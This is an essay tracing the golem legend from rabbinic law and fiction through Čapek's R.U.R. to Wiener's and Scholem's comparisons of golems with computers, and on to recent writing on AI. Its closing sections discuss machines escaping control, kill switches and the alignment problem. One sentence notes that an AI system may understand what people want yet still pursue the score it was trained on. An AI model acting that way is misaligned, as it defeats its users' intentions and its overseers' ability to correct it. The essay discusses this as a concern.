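Jewish scholars had long discussed what a maker may do to his golem. Schäfer writes that a rabbi who turns a golem back into dust may be killing someone if the golem is a human being, but not if it is a lump of clay with borrowed life. According to The New Atlantis, eighteenth-century rabbinic authorities ruled that a golem lacks the protections of a person. These discussions concern the maker's duties toward the golem, whereas Wiener wrote about duties toward other people.

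The fiction deals with duties toward other people. In a version by I. L. Peretz that the Jewish Museum Berlin describes and dates to 1890, the golem smashes buildings and uproots trees. Rabbi Loew stops it and resolves never again to create such a dangerous servant, a lesson about responsibility that applies only to golems.

Paul Wegener, a German actor and director, made three golem films, which Schäfer dates to 1915, 1917 and 1920. In the first, an antique dealer in modern times revives the golem as a servant, and it turns violent after falling in love with the dealer's daughter. Hölzer (2018) notes that Wegener set the second in the real world, where an actor only dresses up as the golem.

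The third film returns to old Prague, where Rabbi Loew makes the golem to save the Jews from expulsion. He learns that it will become dangerous and shuts it down, but his assistant revives it to drive away a rival in love. The golem kills the rival and sets the house on fire. The blame is divided between the maker, who took a precaution, and a user, who defeated it for a selfish reason. Wiener never separated builder from user this clearly, but the film is about clay and magic, not machines. In a later study, Maya Barzilai compares the golem's clay to the mud of the First World War trenches, a comparison that the Jewish Review of Books finds unconvincing. Even if she is right, the connection with modern war is her interpretation, and Wegener did not state it as a lesson.

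The Yiddish poet H. Leivick published his verse play *The Golem* in 1921. Before the golem exists, its phantom begs the rabbi not to create it. The rabbi does so anyway because he wants a defender who can use violence on behalf of people who do not, and the golem ends up killing Jews. The New Atlantis counts the play among the versions in which the golem escapes control, while the Jewish Review of Books describes it as mostly ignoring the classic story in favor of other themes. Both descriptions fit, since Leivick uses the loss of control to ask whether a people can have someone else commit violence for it and stay innocent. This is close to Wiener's account of people who use a machine to escape blame, but Leivick's golem is a lonely, suffering creature, and he did not present it as a machine.

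Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is the best-known story about a maker's duty. The scientist runs from the creature he has brought to life, and Ludewig traces every later disaster to that moment. The creature tells him, "I ought to be thy Adam". Schäfer derives the monster from the golem legend, but the Jewish Review of Books points out that the eloquent, self-conscious monster has little in common with the mute golem. Without evidence that Shelley knew the legend, her novel shows only that the theme of the negligent maker did not depend on it.

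### From a wooden servant to Čapek's robots

The oldest known link between golem-making and mechanical construction dates from 1625. Sefaria's *The Bride of Golem* quotes the Cretan scholar Joseph Solomon Delmedigo on the eleventh-century poet and philosopher Solomon ibn Gabirol. People said that Ibn Gabirol had created a woman who waited on him. When someone denounced him to the authorities, he showed them that she was not a complete creature and returned her to the "pieces and hinges of wood" from which he had made her. Delmedigo added that many similar tales circulated, especially among German Jews.

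The hinges make the woman sound more like an automaton than a man of earth. Her maker also has to explain her to the authorities, though Delmedigo doesn't say what they suspected him of. But Delmedigo was passing on a tale of wonder and did not compare golems with automata. Readers who know about both can see the resemblance more clearly than he expressed it.

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot", which his brother Josef had suggested, in his play *R.U.R.* (1920). In the play, a factory on a remote island makes Robots, artificial people who work without complaint, and sells them around the world. Governments arm them and use them in wars, while humans stop working and having children. Eventually the Robots revolt and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder who had warned against the enterprise.

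Murasov (2006), in *Die Entstehung des neuen Menschen aus dem Geiste der Automation*, finds traces of the golem throughout *R.U.R.* The first Robots were shapeless giants, and the jelly from which the inventor made them recalls the golem's clay. According to Murasov, the main change to the plot is that the creatures win, whereas in the legend a person who knows the secret regains control over the creature.

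Čapek called *R.U.R.* a modern form of the golem legend in a remark that Holý (2018), in *Karel Čapek*, dates to 1935. In the longer Czech quotation given by Horáková (2006), in *85 let Čapkových Robotů a jejich proměn*, Čapek wrote that he noticed the resemblance only after finishing the play, and then told himself that "the Robot is the Golem" in factory mass production. The remark is therefore poor evidence that he set out to adapt the legend, though it is good evidence of what he thought in 1935. Mass production is also a real difference between the two stories, since Rabbi Loew has to control only one golem, while Čapek's factory owners ship robots to every country.

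It is less clear whether Čapek was comparing the golem with a machine. In June 1935 he protested in the newspaper *Lidové noviny* that his Robots were not made of sheet metal and cogs. He had imagined a chemical substance that behaves like living matter. But Horáková notes that the play uses the term "living machine" and treats the Robots as factory products. Josef Čapek dressed them in blue workers' overalls for the Prague production, and the first stage robot in the form of a metal mechanism appeared in Paris in March 1924. European audiences tended to see the Robots as an image of people whom industry had made mechanical, whereas Americans saw them as dangerous machines. In 1935, comparing the golem with a Robot could therefore mean comparing it with either a mechanized human or a machine.

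*R.U.R.* treats obedience more fully than any earlier golem story, showing that artificial servants can be dangerous both when they obey and when they rebel. Obedient Robots kill people in wars because other people arm them and order them to. The Robots rebel only after Dr. Gall, a scientist at the factory, makes some of them more human at the request of Helena, the director's wife.

The makers are also at fault. The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* quotes Čapek's explanation of the two inventors to the London *Saturday Review*. Old Rossum wants to prove that God is unnecessary, while Young Rossum is "not concerned to prove, but to manufacture." Holý reads the play as being about people who acquire enormous powers and want to build a perfect world without thinking about responsibility or consequences. Alquist blames a science and technology that serve only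 profit or delusions of grandeur. Wiener's condemnation of people who use automation for base purposes is very similar, and he knew the play well enough to speak before a performance of it in 1950.

Čapek told the *Saturday Review* that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands". This was plainly a comment on modern science, but it concerns control, while his 1935 remark concerns the golem. A reader has to combine the two to get a warning about technology based on the golem legend.

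### Robots and computers in the 1940s and 1950s

Science fiction writers discussed machine obedience at length without using the golem. Isaac Asimov introduced his three laws of robotics in the story "Runaround" (1942). The second law requires a robot to obey human orders unless this would harm a person, and the third requires it to protect itself. In the story, a man casually orders a robot to fetch a chemical from a dangerous place. The weak order and the robot's need to protect itself balance each other, so the robot follows its rules exactly but runs in circles. Asimov's robot is a machine with a computer for a brain. The golem belonged to an older tradition of fear that a creature will destroy its maker, and Horáková explains that Asimov wanted to free robots from that fear.

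Avram Davidson brought golem and robot together in his story "The Golem", which appeared in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* in March 1955, nine years before Wiener's book. SF Encyclopedia's *Golem* describes the story's title character as a megalomaniac android that menaces a nice old Jewish couple but ends up as a servant by a lucky accident. The comic plot reverses the usual one, since the creature starts as a rebel and becomes obedient. The story treats this obedience as a happy ending, and no character shares Wiener's worry that an obedient servant might be dangerous too.

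Czech writers also kept the golem familiar to the public through Jiří Voskovec and Jan Werich's 1931 play and Martin Frič's 1951 film comedy *The Emperor's Baker and the Baker's Emperor*. At the end of the film, the golem heats a baker's oven. The film treats the golem as a source of power that can serve ordinary people, which is only distantly related to computing.

Evidence from essays and newspapers is much scarcer. The Jewish Review of Books says that people have tried since the beginning of the twentieth century to read the golem story as one about technology out of control. It mentions robots, computers and weapons among the comparisons but gives no early example. If the date of 30 December 1963 is correct, the *Maariv* headline about "Golem B" in Rehovot is the earliest known case of a newspaper calling a particular computer a golem.

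### Who came first

Čapek equated golem and Robot in 1935, before Wiener or Scholem compared the golem with an automaton. If "automaton" covers only devices of metal or clockwork, Čapek's organic Robots do not count, and the earliest explicit comparison known is Wiener's golem passage in *Cybernetics* (1948). Davidson called an android a golem in 1955. Delmedigo's wooden woman is much older but is at most an implied comparison. Scholem was not the first under either definition.

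The evidence is too limited to show who first compared the golem with a computer. Wiener's 1948 list of automata includes both the golem and a device that solves differential equations, but he did not count the golem among the modern machine's ancestors. If a mere likeness is enough, the *Maariv* headline came out before *God and Golem, Inc.*, although Wiener had signed his preface four months earlier. Somebody in Rehovot or at the newspaper may have thought of the name independently. Journalists had also been writing about "electronic brains" in many languages since the 1940s, and any of them could have made the comparison in passing. Scholem may not have been the first to make it, but he developed it in more detail than anyone known before him.

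Scholem has a better claim than Wiener to have first applied the golem's lesson about obedience to the computer. He told the story of the golem's rampage, applied it to a working computer and warned that such a creature might outgrow its maker's control. Wiener had published a deeper argument about obedient machines a year earlier, but he drew it from the tales of the jinni, the broom and the monkey's paw. He called the machine the golem's counterpart but did not use the golem to explain the danger. Čapek had stated all the parts of the lesson by 1935, but in separate remarks. Scholem was therefore probably first, though an earlier example could still turn up in a forgotten newspaper column.

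Wiener has the stronger claim to having linked the golem with the maker's duty, though only in a limited sense. He opened his chapter on sorcery with Rabbi Loew and then held the builders and users of real machines responsible for their purposes, so the legend and the duty are at least part of the same argument. However, he derived the duty from the sins of sorcery and simony, and used the rabbi mainly as an example of a man with a powerful patron. Čapek had accused irresponsible makers in 1920, but he connected his play with the golem only afterwards. No earlier writer is known to have used the golem in an argument about what the builders of actual computers owe to other people.

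## How later writers have used Wiener and Scholem

A year after Scholem spoke at Rehovot, Azriel Rosenfeld, an ordained rabbi who taught computer science at the University of Maryland, asked whether Jewish law could ever count a machine as human. *Religion and the Robot* (Rosenfeld, 1966), published in the Orthodox journal *Tradition*, draws on rabbinic rulings about golems and names neither Wiener nor Scholem.

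### The robot in Jewish law

Rosenfeld used "robot" to mean a computer that could pass the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator converses with the machine by teletype, and the machine passes if he cannot tell it from a human being, however long and cleverly he tries. Rosenfeld expected such a robot to demand civil rights, union hours and the vote, and perhaps to ask to convert to Judaism.

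He considered three possible marks of a human being: human parents, human form and intelligence. To test them, he looked at whom the law forbids people to kill. Eleazar Fleckeles, a rabbi in Prague around 1800, had ruled that it would be murder to let a newborn boy die, even though the boy's eyes were high on his forehead and his mouth was just below them. In the seventeenth century Jacob Hagiz had wondered whether a person without intelligence was legally human, but later authorities rejected the doubt. A child of human parents is therefore human whatever its shape or mind. That leaves open whether something without human parents could also be human.

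Rosenfeld turned to Tzvi Ashkenazi (1658–1718), known as the Chakham Tzevi, who had asked whether a golem could count toward a minyan, the quorum of ten for public prayer. Ashkenazi said no, because Rabbi Zeira had destroyed the man Rava had made and would not have destroyed a human being. His son Jacob Emden and other rabbis added that the golem had no intelligence. Emden compared it to a dog trained to run errands. Rosenfeld noticed that none of them gave the obvious reason, that a golem has no human parents. He inferred that an intelligent golem, one that could have answered Rabbi Zeira, "might well have been regarded as human".

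This is a fairly weak argument from silence. The rabbis were discussing a mute golem, so they needed no reason beyond its muteness. Rosenfeld also cited authorities who held that people cannot create intelligence, and he advised waiting to see what artificial intelligence research would accomplish before deciding.

Rosenfeld asked what obligations people might come to have toward a machine, whereas Wiener had asked about makers' duties to other people. He was closer to Scholem in approving of the work. When some religious critics compared it to building the Tower of Babel, he answered, "Let us build our golems in the sight of God." Nothing in the article suggests that he took this from Scholem's Rehovot speech.

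The debate over the golem's status in Jewish law is more than two centuries older than the computer at Rehovot, and it has continued separately. Nevins's *AI, Autonomous Machines & Halakhah* (2019) connects Jewish law with the new field of machine ethics. Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* (2025) says that countless discussions of AI and Judaism now cite Ashkenazi's question about the minyan. In The Jewish Link's *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (2025), a columnist complains that much Jewish writing on AI begins with the golem's legal status and often ends there.

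Sources' *Autonomy, Automatons, Golems, and Dybbuks* describes a recent case closer to Wiener's subject, in which the Israeli patent authorities were asked to grant a patent to a robot as an inventor. Michael Vigoda, an official expert on Jewish law, compared AI with fruits, pigeons, honey and servants, and concluded that whoever creates an AI owns what it invents. The authorities refused the patent. Vigoda's rule determines who profits from a machine but doesn't address who is responsible for the harm it does.

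### Rabbi Loew's descendants at MIT

Scholem had called von Neumann and Wiener the spiritual descendants of Rabbi Loew. In a more literal story, several computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including Joel Moses, claimed the rabbi as an ancestor. People usually trace this story to Pamela McCorduck's history of artificial intelligence, *Machines Who Think* (1979).

Moses, who was born in Palestine in 1941 and became MIT's provost, begins his memoir, *My Life* (Moses, 2007), by tracing his father's family to Pomerania and Posen and his mother's to Romania. In these opening pages he proudly mentions his father's cousin Bernhard Zondek, who helped invent an early pregnancy test, but does not mention Rabbi Loew. The omission is slightly surprising if the tradition mattered to him, though it doesn't disprove the tradition.

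Such a claim of descent is plausible but hard to check. Moses was born about 330 years after the rabbi died, or about eleven generations at thirty years each. A family tree has 2,048 places eleven generations back, and the Jewish population of central Europe was small, so the rabbi may have a great many living descendants. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for president in 2004, said he was one. The evidence for the MIT scientists' descent is family tradition, which should be treated as a story unless documents support it.

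Even a proven pedigree would not show that the legend had influenced anyone's research. The evidence that people in the field knew the legend is stronger. In *3.1345 Golems (68)*, a 1990 exchange on a scholars' mailing list by Hardison, Falsetti and Even-Zohar, Hardison recommended the discussion of the golem in *Robotics* (1985), edited by MIT's Marvin Minsky. By then it was also common outside the laboratory to compare computers to golems. The Dayton Jewish Observer's *What, if not golems?* quotes the novelist Isaac Bashevis Singer, who asked in 1984 what the computers and robots of the time were "if not golems".

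### Weapons and governing machines

Maya Barzilai's *Golem: Modern Wars and Their Monsters* (2016) connects the golem of the cybernetic age with the arms race. Wiener's missile letter and war game give her good grounds, but he doesn't mention the golem in his pages on nuclear war. The link between golem and bomb is clearer in the period as a whole than in his argument. Scholem's "don't destroy the world" makes the link more directly than Wiener does, though as a joke and without mentioning weapons.

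Collet also connects the golem to the Cold War. She writes that von Neumann's game theory led to automated mutual destruction, and asks whether the electric golem will destroy its creator. She says von Neumann advised on the Cold War for forty years, but he died in 1957.

Collet is more reliable on a misreading of Wiener that lasted for decades in France. In 1948 Father Dubarle, a Dominican friar, wrote in *Le Monde* of a future "governing machine" that might make up for the failings of politicians. In 1972 Jean Roux proposed that a giant computer should first assist governments and later run society automatically, and he called the result direct democracy. According to Collet, readers took Wiener for an advocate of such machines. Some mistook his description of what machines might do for a recommendation. His warning that people who hand their responsibility to a machine will suffer the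 consequences should have prevented this.

### The wish not to know

Lilla's essay *Ignorance and Bliss* opens with Scholem's speech but misdates it to 1969, after Rosenfeld's article. The speech came a year before the article, so anyone relying on Lilla's date to trace who influenced whom would get the order wrong.

Scholem's speech is an odd starting point for discussing the wish not to know. In the Sabbath story, Rabbi Loew gets into trouble because he forgets to remove a slip of paper, and knowing less would not have helped him. Scholem also congratulated the engineers on their knowledge.

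The legend of Jeremiah's golem, which Scholem also told, suits the theme better. In the version that The New Atlantis summarizes, Jeremiah accepts the golem's rebuke and decides that people should study how to make such a creature to understand it, but should not make one. Even this legend forbids only making a golem, not knowing how to make one. Wiener similarly defended research on automata but condemned some of its uses.

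### A modern legend as ancient authority

Bioethicists have drawn more from the golem legend than Wiener or Scholem did. In 2010 Paul Wolpe told a US presidential commission that the legend shows that Judaism is favorable to synthetic biology, the engineering of new forms of life. In his account, Rabbi Loew animates the golem with three letters of "religious genetic code" and can remove one if the creature gets out of control. Wolpe compared this to a safety valve and praised scientists for building one into their products.

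Redfield (2011), in *Cooking the Books*, objects that this golem comes from modern legend, above all from Rosenberg's book, not from the historical Rabbi Loew. He likens Wolpe's method to citing King Arthur as evidence about British government. He adds that scientists had proposed but not yet built in the safety devices Wolpe praised. Redfield finds the same habit in Dena Davis, who in 1999 used Rabbi Loew's easy victory over the golem to argue that Judaism is optimistic about cloning.

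Redfield was writing about biology, but his objection applies to anyone who uses the Prague story to say what Jewish tradition teaches about AI. It applies less to Scholem, who did not present the story as history. Writers can use a legend of any age to illustrate a danger, but they cannot claim the authority of the Talmud for it if someone made it up in 1909.

Rabbi Byron Sherwin took the comparison furthest in *Golems Among Us* (2004). He applied it to genetic engineering, machines and corporations, which the law creates with words, much as a rabbi creates a golem. Sherwin wanted the law to stop treating corporations as persons, so that courts could hold their owners and managers directly responsible. Wiener, who had described corporations as machines of flesh and blood, might have sympathized.

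Charles Rubin complains in his New Atlantis review that it is often unclear whether Sherwin gets his conclusions from the legend or reads them into it. Rubin's best example is the Talmudic saying that people can be God's partners in creation, which Sherwin uses to defend technology. In the Talmud, the saying is about a judge who gives a completely true verdict, and it has no obvious connection with inventing things.

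### Scholem and Wiener in recent writing on AI

Since chatbots became popular, several writers have presented Scholem as a prophet. The attorney Michael Rosen does so in the Washington Examiner, in an extract from his book *Like Silicon From Clay* (2025). He gives a longer version of Scholem's warning, in which the golem may outgrow its maker's control "and develop destructive potentialities". Rosen thinks Scholem identified the critical issue in modern technology, which is how to encourage invention while keeping machines under supervision and making sure they benefit the many and not the few. The lines he quotes support the point about supervision but don't cover who should benefit.

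Some of Rosen's details are also doubtful. He calls Golem Aleph only the second computer Israel had seen, but it was the second that the Weizmann Institute had built, and the institute had already acquired an American one. He also lists silicon and clay among the similarities between computer and golem, but that pairing comes from Rosen's title. Scholem compared letters with digits.

Rosen recommends voluntary guidelines and a kill switch. The golem legend seems to support the switch, but it also illustrates Wiener's doubts about relying on one, because the rabbi was away when the golem began its rampage.

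Rosen also divides current opinion into four schools, according to whether people think AI is autonomous and whether they welcome it. Wiener fits none of them. He regarded machines as automatic, not autonomous, as do the critics who, in Rosen's scheme, play down AI's importance. But he thought an automatic machine could ruin its owner or start a war because it has no purposes except the ones people gave it.

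Rabbi Richard Baroff comes closer to that idea in *Is Artificial Intelligence the New 'Golem'?*. He writes that some golems took their instructions too literally because they had no sense of context, and he connects this with the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems do what people intend. He writes that people need to know that a machine understands what they are and are not asking for, that they can correct it in time, and that they can turn it off. He then praises Scholem's foresight in naming the computer Golem Aleph.

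Scholem deserves some credit for seeing that computers could be both useful and dangerous, and Baroff expressly claims no more than that for him. Scholem did not foresee the alignment problem as Baroff defines it. In the story he told at Rehovot, the golem does not misunderstand an order, and Scholem's warning is about strength and control. Wiener raised the questions about unintended instructions and timely correction, but Baroff does not mention him. Rosenberg's golem takes orders literally and would have suited Baroff's point, but neither Wiener nor Scholem used that trait.

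Readers who know the title of Wiener's *God & Golem, Inc.* expect a golem in its argument. The You On AI Encyclopedia, an online reference site, describes the golem in its entry on the book as able to act for reasons of its own. Wiener feared machines that carry out their orders exactly, and he told no story about a golem acting for its own reasons.

The entry's other claims vary in accuracy. It correctly says that Wiener saw a danger of catastrophe in the gap between what people ask for and what they should have asked for, though "alignment" is a later word for it. It also makes the builder of a learning machine responsible for whatever the machine does later. That rule is clearer than any Wiener gave, since he put at least as much of the burden on the person who lets the machine decide. Finally, it calls machines that copy themselves categorically different from those that do not, but Wiener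 wrote his chapters on reproduction to weaken such sharp divisions.

Other writers compare golems with AI without drawing on Wiener or Scholem. In *Three Golems I Have Known*, Dauber (2023) treats a medieval commentary on the Book of Creation as a programmer's manual. In the commentary, the maker has to walk around the buried figure 442 times, reciting an alphabet on each circuit. Dauber also calls Rabbi Zeira's question to the man Rava made a Talmudic Turing test. His programming comparison resembles Scholem's comparison of letters and digits, but this is poor evidence that Scholem started the fashion, because Dauber does not mention the Rehovot speech and anyone who knows both subjects could think of the comparison.

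### Do the texts anticipate worries about AI?

The case for Wiener as an early thinker on AI alignment rests on the bottle factory and the war game, not on the golem. He gave the reasoning without using the word "alignment", and his argument also applies to today's faster learning machines. He did not anticipate systems that learn from enormous collections of human writing. Some of these systems can often tell what a person meant by a clumsy request, which makes literal misunderstanding less likely, but a system may understand what people want and still pursue the score it was trained on.

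Scholem's case is less developed, because he did not explain how a computer would outgrow its maker's control. People who already worry about AI can see their concern in his warning, but so can people with quite different worries. In *The Golem Legend and the Enigma of Facebook*, Ambrus cites Wiener as someone who linked the golem with technology, then applies the legend to a social network. He locates the danger in a tension between the golem's human and subhuman sides. That tension explains nothing in Wiener's argument, in which a machine can do harm without having a human side.

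The objection that these writers read the present into the past is strongest for the golem legend itself. Vudka (2020), in *Golem in the age of artificial intelligence*, calls the golem one of the earliest prototypes of AI and writes that in most stories it escapes its masters and wreaks havoc. Rubin, relying on Idel's survey of the sources, finds that the great majority of traditional golems are neither useful nor dangerous. Their claims differ because Vudka writes about film, where runaway golems are common, while Rubin considers some 1,500 years of mostly religious texts. Vudka's "most stories" is therefore wrong for the tradition as a whole. Apprich's *Introduction* similarly distorts the history by dating the appearance of golem-making techniques in Kabbalistic records to the advent of modernity, although the Rhineland pietists were writing them down by the thirteenth century.

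Rubin also finds that the golem plays a "minuscule part" in Wiener's book beyond the title, and that Scholem used it far more systematically, if lightheartedly. This is a fair judgment of the golem's place in each text, but it doesn't show which has more to offer on AI, and Wiener's book has the better argument about machines.

In 2008 Collet predicted that nobody would call a computer a golem again unless artificial intelligence made a huge leap forward. By then, she wrote, people feared hackers and programmers more than the machines. AI has since made that leap, and writers have gone back to the golem and to Scholem's speech. The speech had been in print since 1966, so their renewed interest owes more to what AI can now do than to what Scholem foresaw.
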